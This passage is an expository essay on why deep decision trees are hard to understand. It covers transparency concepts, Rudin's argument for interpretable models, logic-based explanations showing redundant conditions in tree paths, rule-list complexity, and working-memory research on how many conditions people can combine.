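# Why deep decision trees are hard to understand, and the limits of inherently interpretable models

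## Decision trees and the claim that a transparent model can be understood

A decision tree is a model that reaches a prediction through a series of simple questions, each about one feature of the case. Computers have built such trees from data for decades (CART, the classic method, dates from 1984), and trees remain common in fields where a wrong decision can do serious harm, partly because anyone can inspect one and see how it works. This also gives them a reputation for being easy to understand. Yet many people also believe that nobody, including machine-learning experts, can understand a tree ten or more questions deep. Both beliefs can be true only if seeing every step of a model differs from understanding it.

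Imagine a bank that uses this tree to decide on loan applications:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
├─ yes: refuse
└─ no: Income above $40,000?
       ├─ yes: approve
       └─ no: Debts above $5,000?
              ├─ yes: refuse
              └─ no: approve
```

Each question is a test, and each of the four endpoints is a leaf, which holds a prediction. An applicant's answers lead from the top of the tree to one leaf. Someone who has missed no payment, earns $30,000 and owes $8,000 answers no, no and yes, and ends at a refusal. The tests from the top to a leaf make up a path, and the depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path. This tree has a depth of three, although an applicant with a missed payment reaches a leaf after one test. Each path amounts to an if-then rule, so a tree has as many rules as leaves, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining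 Interpretable Models* (2025) points out.

Analysts rarely write such a tree by hand; they have a program learn it from past cases. In the procedure Räz (2024) describes in *ML interpretability*, the program tries every feature and every cut-off value, then splits the cases into two groups using the test that leaves the smallest error. It repeats the search within each group until the tree reaches a set size, then prunes tests that add too little accuracy to justify the extra size.

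Decision trees are one kind of inherently interpretable model, meaning a model designed for people to read directly. A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. In a rule set the order does not matter, so a bank might refuse a loan if any of the rules applies. Linear models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A point score is a linear model with few features and small whole-number weights, simple enough for a doctor to total by hand. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that differences in income, for example, can matter a lot among low earners and hardly at all among high earners. A black box is a model that is too complicated to read or that its owner keeps secret. Its users have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of the model's behaviour that a separate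 procedure produces after training.

*Overfitting and pruning*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, says that "Decision trees are easily interpretable", but adds that changing a few examples can produce a completely different tree. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* considers trees inherently interpretable because they define rules. Neither source limits its claim to trees of a particular size.

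### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without settling what they meant, and distinguished three meanings of "transparent". The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the entire model at once and work through every calculation from a given case to its prediction in reasonable time. Many experiments on interpretability measure simulation, which is working out what a model will predict for a given case. Decomposability requires only that each part of the model make sense by itself. For example, one node of a medical tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern neural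 networks.

A tree as small as the bank's is transparent in both of the first two senses, but a larger tree may meet only one of them. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) uses trees with a small linear formula in each leaf, and states that such a tree stays decomposable however big it gets, but that a person can simulate it only if it is not too deep. Each test in a tree of 700 is still easy to read on its own, and the difficulty comes from having so many.

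Lipton also distinguished between simulating a single prediction of a tree and simulating the whole tree. The total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of a path, so someone could easily work out one prediction in a tree too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. Lipton therefore holds that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point in arguing that a person cannot simulate a model with a very large number of simple rules, but might be able to simulate a neural network with no hidden layers.

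This argument rests on the limits of human cognition, and Lipton offers no measurement to support it. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but says the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That range would still be wide enough to include both a tree of ten leaves and a tree of a thousand.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of inherently interpretable models, objects to post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes the model. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be an equivalent model, making the black box unnecessary. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about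 the other 10%, and readers have no way to tell which group their own case belongs to.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions even though race is not an input to the model.

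Her main case is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If the people who enter them make a typing error in 1% of entries, Rudin points out, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake (the exact figure, 1 − 0.99^130, is about 73%). The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Against it she sets a rule list that a learning program called CORELS found:

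- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. A judge can see at once that the list does not use the current charge. Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, and she suggests a rule that nobody should deploy one where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her rule depends on how often small models do perform equally well, which is an empirical question.

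None of this commits Rudin to the view that any tree is readable. Older methods such as CART pick their tests one at a time without looking ahead, and she says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Her remedy is to make size part of what the learning program minimises:

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

The analyst chooses λ. At 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. But optimal small trees are hard to compute. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review by Rudin and colleagues, still lists them first among the field's technical challenges.

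Rudin grants in an appendix that the best available model might fill several pages, but answers that the explanation for any one person can still be very short. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever any of several hundred combinations holds, one of them being "at least one recent delinquency AND high percentage of delinquent trades". A client who meets that combination can see that one line, which is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her record.

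This is a good answer for refusals. But it depends on the example's assumption that the bank owes nobody an explanation for an approval. To explain an approval, the bank would have to show that none of the several hundred combinations applies. A tree makes this easier, since every applicant, approved or refused, ends on exactly one path. A refused client may also want to know more than the one combination she was shown, because she could clear up the delinquency and then fall under another. An auditor who wants to know how the bank treats young applicants in general learns almost nothing from single lines.

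The fragment is perfectly faithful but badly incomplete, where completeness is the share of the model's workings that an explanation covers. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Gilpin and colleagues, instead uses "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes the system's operation, which is closer to faithfulness. Some authors call faithfulness "soundness". Gilpin and colleagues also point out that it is hard to make an explanation both complete and understandable, and they therefore recommend judging a method by the full range of trade-offs it offers, not by a single one.

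### Transparency without understanding

For Kacper Sokol, Peter Flach and Julia Vogt, a model that people can inspect is where the work begins. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as whatever leads to understanding, and write it as a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". For the bank's tree, transparency is the printed diagram. The background knowledge is knowing to start at the top and follow the answers, and knowing what the bank counts as a debt. The reader must then reason through the tests, which takes a few seconds when there are three. As the tree grows, the diagram is still there and still accurate, and the reader knows as much as before, but many people can no longer process the structure well enough to do the reasoning.

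Sokol and Flach propose leaving that part to an algorithm. It can search a tree of any size for a leaf next to the applicant's that has a different prediction, and report the difference. The applicant with $8,000 of debts would learn that the bank would have approved the loan had the debts been $5,000 or less. This is a contrastive explanation: it states which feature changes would have led to a different prediction.

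They also do not accept simulation as proof of understanding. A clerk can follow a path correctly every time without understanding the policy as a whole. They suggest it is better to question people about what they have understood, as schools do. This test is more demanding than Lipton's strictest sense of transparency.

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) apply the argument directly to Rudin's programme. They hold that transparency is necessary but insufficient, because a model can be clear to the engineers who built it and to specialists in the field but mean nothing to a patient. People shown a drawing of a tree also tend to assume that the feature in the first test is the most important, which need not be true. In the bank's tree, for example, the first test would decide very little if hardly any applicant had missed a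 payment. Sokol and Vogt also observe that Rudin mentions the problem of overwhelmingly large models only briefly in her appendix, and that the field has mostly ignored its implications. If a separate procedure has to pick out the relevant fragment of a model, the model is no longer its own explanation, and the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation starts to blur.

Rudin disagrees with Sokol and Vogt less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fragments that an algorithm extracts directly from a tree are true of the tree, which is what Rudin cares about most, and Sokol and Vogt agree that high-stakes fields need models of the kind she recommends. They disagree about whether anything more is needed once such a model exists. The distinction between whether an explanation is true and whether people understand it is also useful in research. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged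 Sword* (2023) chose trees and logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) for its experiments because their explanations are faithful by construction, so a false explanation cannot be the cause when a participant misunderstands.

A decision tree is sometimes hard to understand because its form does not suit the pattern it models. Suppose people repay when their savings exceed their debts. This rule is easy to state, but an ordinary tree cannot express it exactly, because each test compares one feature with one fixed number. The tree has to approximate the slanted boundary in steps, with rules such as "savings above 1,000 and debts below 1,000" and "savings above 2,000 and debts below 2,000". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses this case in the abstract form y = x and judges the resulting rules to be as informative to a human as the weights of a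 neural network. The tree might predict well, but someone could read every rule without realizing that repayment depends on whether savings exceed debts.

### Simple in different ways

Räz, a philosopher of science, asks when a person grasps what a trained model does across all possible inputs, which is a narrower question than the one Sokol and his co-authors ask. Even on this question, linear models and trees have little in common.

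People understand a linear model from the form of its equation. An extra $1,000 of income changes the result by the same amount for every applicant, so someone who knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere. But in the bank's tree, income matters for applicants with a clean record and not for those who have missed a payment, and nobody could infer one fact from the other. The reader has to learn how the tree divides up the whole range of cases and then look up the prediction in each region, because knowing a hundred leaves of a large tree guarantees nothing about the rest.

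A tree that grows without limit can also fit any finite data set perfectly, so it can imitate arbitrarily complicated functions, and Räz sees no sense in calling such functions interpretable. Only small trees qualify, but Räz declines to say how small, because interpretability decreases gradually as a tree grows. It also depends on the number of input features, how sharply the effect of a single feature can bend, and how features interact, and these factors trade off against one another. Even a small tree can combine several features in one prediction, which normally makes a model harder to interpret, but people can read the tree because the combination is a series of yes-or-no answers. An additive model allows no interactions but lets each feature's curve take almost any shape, and people read it by plotting one curve at a time. Without a single scale for interpretability, a principled cut-off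 will be hard to find. Räz still rejects Lipton's suggestion that interpretability is ill-defined, because for any particular kind of model one can say quite clearly what a reader understands and how.

### The claim about depth ten

The claim is that no one, however expert, can understand a decision tree whose longest path has ten or more tests. The closest published statements appear to be in two papers by Ghose and Ravindran, but neither makes this claim. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) describes the limit as a matter of opinion, since some people might accept a tree of depth 15 and others might stop at 10. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) also treats the limit as subjective and leaves open whether trees are interpretable up to a depth of 5 or of 10.

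Other papers differ on how deep an interpretable tree can be. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) follows earlier work in limiting its trees to depth six for interpretability. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares depth limits of 4 and 20 and criticizes the deeper trees because their explanations go well beyond five to nine conditions, a ceiling it attributes to Feldman (2000). *Data Selection* (2022) says only that a tree of depth 5 is likely easier to understand than one of depth 50. By contrast, *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) chose depth 10 as "a good candidate" for a tree that participants in a user study could cope with. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey of the field, requires that a person be able to think about a simulatable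 model as a whole, but gives no figure.

A depth of ten is a rule of thumb, and no study seems to have established it, or any other depth, as the point at which people stop understanding a tree. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al., 2016), the main experiment on reading trees, measured how well people performed four types of tasks with trees to learn which properties affect how easily people understand them.

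The claim also combines things that need separate evidence, one of which is understanding a single prediction. In a tree of depth ten, this means following at most ten tests, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* notes that depth sets the upper bound on the length of such an explanation. Following ten yes-or-no questions on paper is not hard, but it may be hard to say what the ten conditions mean in combination.

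Understanding the whole model is a far bigger task, because it means reading every test in the tree, and a tree of depth d can have up to 2^d − 1 of them. The limit is 7 tests at depth three, 63 at depth six and 1,023 at depth ten, with 1,024 leaves. These are maximums, so depth is a poor measure of how much there is to read. If the bank's tree continued in the same lopsided way, with one branch ending at every test, it would reach depth ten with only eleven leaves.

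How easily a tree can be understood also depends on the reader. *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead* (2023) describes a tree that classifies ripeness from colour values. It argues that machine-learning experts may be satisfied with the numerical ranges for each class, while other users may need the same rules in a more intuitive form, such as the regions of colour they pick out. Such expertise helps with reading the notation but does not obviously help with the number of rules, since a tree of depth ten requires no technical knowledge that the bank's tree does not. The words "even experts" are therefore a claim about how much a trained person can hold in mind at once, and only experiments can settle whether practice in a field raises that amount.

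## What can be proved about large trees

A decision tree's depth does not determine its size. A binary tree of depth d, where every test has two possible answers, has between d + 1 and 2^d leaves, so a tree of depth ten can have anywhere from 11 to 1,024. A binary tree always has one more leaf than it has tests, because each new test replaces one leaf with two.

| Tree of depth ten | Smallest | Largest |
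|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10 | 1,023 |
| Leaves | 11 | 1,024 |
| Shortest path | 1 test | 10 tests |
| Average path, if every leaf receives equally many cases | 5.9 tests | 10 tests |

The smallest tree is a chain, equivalent to a rule list with ten one-condition rules and a default, and it would fit on an index card. The largest would fill more than twenty pages at fifty tests per page.

Trees learned from real data can fall anywhere in this range. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports on trees trained on 80 public datasets and gives details for 30 of them. One tree, trained on credit data, had a depth of ten and 50 leaves. Another, trained on a letter-recognition task, had a depth of six and 64 leaves, the most that depth allows. A tree trained on the splice dataset had a depth of 88 and 89 leaves, the fewest possible. Depth alone therefore does not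 determine how hard a tree is to read. A rule against trees deeper than ten would exclude the splice tree but allow a tree with 1,024 leaves.

### Long paths with few features

Depth can also overstate how complicated a single prediction is, because a path can test the same feature many times. For example, four tests showing that an applicant's income is above $40,000, below $80,000, above $60,000 and below $70,000 reduce to one statement, that the income is between $60,000 and $70,000. The splice data have only two features, so even the path of 88 tests uses at most two.

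Souza and colleagues proposed in 2022 counting the distinct features on a path as well as its tests, as Acharya summarizes in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*. Like CART, their learning program scores each possible test by how mixed the classes remain after the split, but it favors features that the path already uses by slightly lowering their scores. With a 3% reduction and a maximum depth of six, the average number of features behind a prediction across 20 datasets fell from 3.97 with CART to 2.93. Accuracy was practically the same, at 82.3% against 82.2%. The worst case improved less, from 5.19 features to 4.69.

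Souza and colleagues also proved that some tree always uses the fewest possible features per path while keeping its depth within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. So using fewer features need not make a tree much deeper.

The count also has limits. Repeated tests on a numeric feature always merge into one range, but repeated tests on a categorical feature, such as occupation, may merge into a long list of permitted values. Acharya adds that one obscure feature can confuse people more than three familiar ones.

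### Simple rules that need large trees

Some patterns are easy to state but need a very large tree. Suppose ten switches control a lamp, which is on only when an odd number of them are up. This function is called parity, and a tree that tests one switch at a time needs 1,024 leaves to represent it, one for each combination of switch positions.

If the path to a leaf skips one of the switches, two cases that differ only in that switch can reach the leaf and get the same prediction. The lamp is on in one case and off in the other, so the prediction is wrong for one of them. A correct tree must therefore test all ten switches on every path. Each leaf then covers only one combination of switch positions, so the tree needs 1,024 leaves, no matter which program learns it.

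A rule set can also grow when someone turns it into a tree. Izza and colleagues use a function that is true when both features in at least one pair are true. For example, a bank might refuse a loan if an applicant shows both warning signs in any of several pairs. With one pair, the tree has three leaves. With two pairs it has seven, because an applicant can fail to match the first pair in two ways (by lacking the first sign, or by having the first but not the second), and the tree must repeat the second pair's tests under both. Each further pair doubles the number of leaves and adds one, so five pairs need a tree with 63 leaves and a depth of ten, while the rule set has five rules with two conditions each.

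An ordinary tree can only approximate the rule that people repay when their savings exceed their debts. Suppose savings and debts are both spread evenly between zero and $10,000. One way to build the tree is to divide the savings range into k equal strips and choose a single cut-off for debts in each. On a graph, the boundary between the two predictions then looks like a staircase along the diagonal. The tree has 2k leaves and gets 1/(4k) of the cases wrong, namely those in the small triangles between the stairs and the diagonal. Reducing the error to 1% takes 50 leaves and a depth of six, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 500 leaves and a depth of nine. A linear model gets every case right by subtracting debts from savings and checking whether the result is positive.

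In both examples, the size of the tree depends on which features it can test. If the analyst adds "savings minus debts" as a feature, a single test is enough. If one feature records whether the number of raised switches is odd, the tree for the lamp needs only two leaves. A very large tree may therefore mean that the pattern is complicated or that the learning program wasn't given the right feature.

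### A neural network rewritten as a tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Çağlar Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite a neural network as a tree that gives exactly the same outputs, an extreme case of a model that is transparent but not readable. The simplest case is a network built from rectified linear units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Once the units with positive totals are known, the rest of the network is multiplication and addition, which simplifies to one linear formula.

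The rewriting turns each unit into a test. The top of the tree tests whether the first unit's total is positive, the next level tests the second unit's total, and so on. Totals in later layers depend on which earlier units are active, but the path already records this, so along a given path each total is a linear formula in the original inputs. Each path ends in a leaf with the formula for the network's output.

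A network with ten such units becomes a tree of depth ten with up to 1,024 leaves. Removing combinations of answers that contradict each other can shrink the tree a lot. With only two inputs and all ten units in one layer, at most 56 leaves remain. But a network of 100 units, which is tiny by current standards, could have up to 2^100 leaves, or about 10^30. The tests are also harder to read than the bank's, since each compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with zero.

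This tree is complete and perfectly faithful to the network. Anyone with a calculator and enough time could follow a case through it. If being a tree were enough to make a model understandable, every network of this kind would already be understandable.

### Paths that contain more than the reason

Large trees are hard to read as a whole, but their defenders often argue that a reader needs only one path to understand one prediction. Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues dispute this because a path can include conditions that have nothing to do with the prediction.

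The bank's tree already has this problem. The path to refusal for the applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $8,000 has three conditions, and one is that she has missed no payments. The bank would have refused her even if she had missed a payment, so her clean record is not part of the reason. A clerk who read out the path as an explanation would be listing a point in her favour as a reason for refusing her.

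Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make this precise. Let f be the model and v the case that needs explaining. A set of features S is sufficient if

for every possible case x: if x and v have the same values on all features in S, then f(x) = f(v).

A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Researchers call this an "abductive explanation" or "PI-explanation". Testing the removal of one feature at a time is enough, because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee that already holds.

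The smallest example is a tree for "x1 or x2", where both features are either 0 or 1:

```
x1 = 1?
├─ yes: predict 1
└─ no: x2 = 1?
       ├─ yes: predict 1
       └─ no: predict 0
```

A case with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 goes through both tests and gets the prediction 1. But x2 = 1 guarantees this prediction whatever x1 is, so the minimal sufficient explanation is x2 = 1 alone. The test on x1 is redundant for explaining this case, even though removing either test from the tree would change some predictions.

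A contrastive explanation has a matching definition. It is a minimal set of features C for which

there is some case x that has the same values as v on all features outside C, but f(x) ≠ f(v).

The refused applicant has two contrastive explanations, each with one feature. A higher income would have changed the decision, and so would lower debts. Her minimal sufficient explanation consists of income and debts together. In general, every minimal sufficient explanation includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to change, and the prediction could change with them. This theorem lets a program compute all the explanations of one kind from a complete list of the other.

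Taken literally, the definition fixes the applicant's income at exactly $30,000 and her debts at exactly $8,000. Izza and colleagues prefer to take the conditions from the path, which gives the more useful statement that the bank refuses anyone with an income of $40,000 or less and debts above $5,000. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends both definitions to models that predict a number. The analyst chooses a tolerance, and features count as sufficient if fixing them keeps the prediction within it. For a model that sets interest rates, the tolerance might be half a percentage point.

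A case can have several minimal sufficient explanations, and some may use features that its path never tests. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment, earns $30,000 and owes $8,000. Her path tests only for the missed payment, which is sufficient for a refusal. But her income and debts together are also sufficient, as they were for the other applicant. If the bank told her only about the missed payment, she could correct that and still be refused the loan.

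### How to find the shorter reason

The main worked example in this research is a decision tree that uses a finished noughts and crosses board to predict whether player X has won. OSDT, a program Rudin co-authored, produced the tree. OSDT searches for trees that are both accurate and small, so this tree was designed to be interpretable.

```
X in the centre?
├─ yes: win
└─ no: X in the top left?
       ├─ yes: X in the bottom left?
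       │       ├─ yes: win
       │       └─ no: X in the top right?
       │              ├─ yes: win
       │              └─ no: no win
       └─ no: X in the bottom right?
              ├─ no: no win
              └─ yes: X in the bottom left?
                      ├─ yes: win
                      └─ no: X in the top right?
                             ├─ yes: win
                             └─ no: no win
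```

Take a board where X holds the top right and bottom right corners but not the centre or either left-hand corner. The path to its prediction has five tests and ends at "win". Yet two of the five conditions are enough, because the tree predicts a win whenever X holds both right-hand corners. (This guarantees the prediction, not the result of the game. The tree is right about 83% of the time.)

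Izza and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding such a reason. It starts with all the features on the path and considers them one at a time. For each feature, the program lets its value vary and walks down the tree from the top. At a test on a feature that may vary, it follows both branches. At a test on a feature that is still fixed, it follows only the branch that agrees with the original path. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different prediction, the feature matters and the program fixes it again. Otherwise the program leaves it out for good. On the board above, the steps are:

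| Feature that may now vary | Can the walk reach "no win"? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | No | Leave out |
| Top left | No | Leave out |
| Bottom right | Yes, if X is not there | Keep |
| Bottom left | No | Leave out |
| Top right | Yes, if X is not there | Keep |

Removing redundant features from an explanation takes polynomial time, at most proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. In the 2020 experiments, it took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one learning program and 0.29 seconds for another. The resulting explanation is minimal because no remaining feature can be removed, but considering the features in a different order may produce a shorter one. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

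### Redundancy without limit

A path in a decision tree can test every feature even when one feature is enough to explain the prediction. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function of m yes-or-no features that is true if at least one of them is true. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a yes makes the function true and leads to a leaf. A no leaves the same problem with one feature fewer, and this repeats until no features remain. Every tree that computes this function exactly therefore has a path with m − 1 noes followed by a yes. That yes is sufficient by itself to explain the prediction, so with a hundred features, 99 of the 100 conditions on the path are redundant.

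Izza and colleagues also work out which trees have no redundancy, meaning that the conditions on every path form a minimal sufficient explanation. They consider this a very restricted class and expect that learned trees will hardly ever belong to it.

All 24 example trees they list from textbooks, surveys and other publications contain at least one redundant path. One is the opening example of the 1984 book that introduced CART, where two of the four paths are redundant. The list is not a random sample of published trees, but it shows that authors and readers have overlooked the problem for decades. Trees from programs that search for the best small tree are no better. In four trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, including six of the eight paths in the noughts-and-crosses tree.

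The learned trees came from a commercial program called Interpretable AI, with a maximum depth of six, and an older one called ITI, with no depth limit. On average, 32% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 47% of those in ITI's were redundant. These paths covered 20% and 38% of all possible combinations of feature values, respectively, and as much as 98% for some trees. The coverage percentages count every combination equally, however rare it is in practice, so they do not measure how many applicants or patients would get a redundant explanation.

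The reductions in the shallow trees were also modest. On the redundant paths in Interpretable AI's trees, between 17% and 45% of the features could be removed on average, depending on the dataset. On a path with six features, that means one or two, and occasionally three.

Paths in deep trees contain many more tests that can be removed. In a tree of depth 48 that ITI learned from thyroid data, a path of 40 tests had minimal explanations with five or six features. Part of this reduction arises because path length counts tests, while explanation length counts features, and a path can test the same feature more than once. On the adult census data, for example, a path of 16 tests was reduced to eight features, but the dataset has only 12 features, so at least four of the tests must have used a feature that was already tested. Merging the repeated tests into ranges would have shortened the path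 without any logical analysis.

Removing redundancy from a path can also leave many possible explanations. On insurance data, one path of ten tests had 39 different minimal explanations, each with two to four features. Each correctly explains the model's prediction, and there is no logical reason to prefer one.

### Rule lists and rule sets

Rule lists and rule sets avoid some of the repetition in trees, but explaining their predictions can be harder. Each rule in a list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so its own conditions may not fully explain the prediction. In Rudin's re-arrest list, a woman of 30 with one prior offence matches none of the three rules, so she gets the default, "predict no arrest". The default has no conditions of its own, so the explanation has to come from the rules that did not apply. Her age and number of priors are together enough to guarantee the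 prediction. Her sex and number of priors are also enough, because the first rule covers only men and the other two require at least two priors.

A person can work this out in a minute for three rules, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove in *No silver bullet* (2023) that for rule lists of any length, even deciding whether some change to the features would alter the prediction is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a rule list. Each early rule predicts 0 for cases that break one of the puzzle's constraints, so only a case that satisfies every constraint reaches a rule that predicts 1. Changing the prediction from 0 to 1 therefore requires solving the puzzle. The same question is easy for a tree, because a program can check every leaf that has a different prediction.

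The result concerns the worst case as lists grow, and it does not imply that a list of three rules is hard to understand. In the experiments, a computer needed only a small fraction of a second per case to check lists that a standard program had learned. The obvious explanation of a case consists of the conditions of the rule that applied plus one failed condition from each earlier rule. For the worst datasets, about 50% of this explanation was unnecessary on average, compared with about 60% for Interpretable AI's trees.

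Rule sets have no order, so two rules can apply to the same case and disagree. One of a bank's rules might approve anyone with an income above $40,000 while another refuses anyone who has missed a payment. If both rules apply to an applicant, the tie-breaking method determines the answer, and neither rule is a sufficient reason for it. This cannot happen in a tree, because every case follows exactly one path.

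Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts in rule sets from two public toolkits. They took every pair of rules with different predictions and checked whether any possible case satisfied both. In rule sets from Orange, which had 175 rules on average, about half of these pairs conflicted. With Boomer the figure was 99%, but Boomer is designed to combine the votes of many overlapping rules to gain accuracy.

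They also looked for unnecessary conditions. A condition can be unnecessary because of facts about the world. If a rule already requires a salary and only adults have salaries, "older than 10" adds nothing. A condition can also be unnecessary because another rule with the same prediction already covers the cases that removing it would let in. This second kind appeared in all 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used toolkit, for which the analysis finished in time, and on average it affected a third of their conditions. In the Interpretable AI trees that had any, the share was about 10%. Orange's rule sets had almost none, but in these experiments their rules often contradicted each other, which the trees' rules never did.

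Siala and colleagues also prove when a person can read the explanation directly from the rules. If no rules conflict, the conditions of the rule that applies are a sufficient reason for the prediction. If the rules also contain no unnecessary conditions, that reason is minimal.

### Redundant paths and readable trees

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means that explanations are short. They prove that a path is often not the shortest reason for a prediction, which is a serious objection to presenting paths as explanations. But a person may easily follow a path that is longer than necessary. For example, the five questions about the noughts-and-crosses board take only a few seconds to answer, even though three of them are unnecessary.

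Redundancy is not a reliable sign of difficulty either. The function that is true when at least one of ten features is true has a tree that is a chain with eleven leaves. Most people would see the pattern at once, yet one of its paths has nine unnecessary conditions out of ten, the most a path of that length can have. The tree for the ten switches is much harder to read but has no redundancy, because every one of its 1,024 paths needs all ten conditions. Real trees also show that large trees can have less redundancy than small ones. The largest tree in the 2020 experiments, with 2,429 leaves for recognizing letters, had redundancy in only 6% of its paths. In a tree with eight leaves for heart scans, 87% of the paths were redundant.

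A shorter reason can also be harder to check. To confirm that a case follows a path, a reader compares it with the tests on that path, at most ten in a tree of depth ten. To confirm that two features are sufficient, the reader has to check that they rule out every leaf with a different prediction. The noughts-and-crosses tree has three such leaves, while a full tree of depth ten with its leaves split equally between two classes has 512. In practice, most people could check the path themselves but would have to trust the program that found the shorter reason.

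It is unknown how many people could find the shorter reason without a program. *No silver bullet* suggests that most would not see from the diagram that the two right-hand corners are sufficient, but it reports no experiment on this. The paper does include a similar analysis done by hand, on a published heart-disease tree that could not be obtained in a form a computer could analyse. This analysis found that at least ten of the 19 tests on one path were unnecessary. It was done by specialists in this kind of reasoning, and even they gave only a minimum.

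## Laboratory psychology on how many conditions a person can combine

Researchers who want to limit the size of models often appeal to experiments on memory. Sokol and Vogt, for example, cite a 1956 article by George Miller for the claim that people can hold only seven objects, plus or minus two, in working memory, which stores what they are currently thinking about. Miller's number comes from tasks that have little in common with reading a tree. If the same limit did apply to reading one, a path of ten tests would be slightly too long for almost everyone.

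### Seven items or four

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews three kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a single tone and had to identify it. They never made mistakes when only two or three different tones were used, but often did with five or more, and most people can reliably tell only about six pitches apart. In another, people heard a list once and repeated it from memory, managing about nine binary digits or five one-syllable words. In the third, people saw a pattern of dots for a fifth of a second and reported how many there were, making no errors with up to five or six dots. Miller suspected it was only a coincidence that all these limits were close to seven.

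In each case, participants had to respond to something they could no longer see or hear, whereas a printed tree stays on the page. Miller objected when people applied the number to text. Landscape architects had used it to win local laws restricting the number of items on a billboard, which hurt small motels that needed the space to list what they offered. In a letter reproduced in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two* (Tufte, 2003), Miller writes that neither the limit on telling simple stimuli apart nor the limit on immediate recall "has anything to do with a person's capacity to comprehend printed text".

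Later research lowered the number. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that people can hold about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items strongly linked in long-term memory. The twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks to someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. People can remember more than four items when they can group them or silently repeat them, so experimenters have to prevent both to measure the underlying limit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan blocked silent repetition, people recalled about three chunks however long the list was.

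Cowan also excludes experiments in which a display stays visible while people respond, because they could look again and refill their memory, and their answers would not reveal how much they could hold. A person reading a printed tree can also look again. A small working memory makes the reader look back at the page more often, which takes time and allows mistakes, but it doesn't set a maximum length for a path.

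### Variables that people must consider together

The experiment in *How many variables can humans process?* (Graeme Halford and colleagues, 2005) is more relevant because participants had the material in front of them as they worked. It tested how well people understand interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reused the task and includes bar graphs about cakes. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, there is a two-way interaction. If this difference in preference between the flavours is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way. Each further variable adds another level of comparison and doubles the number of bars, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

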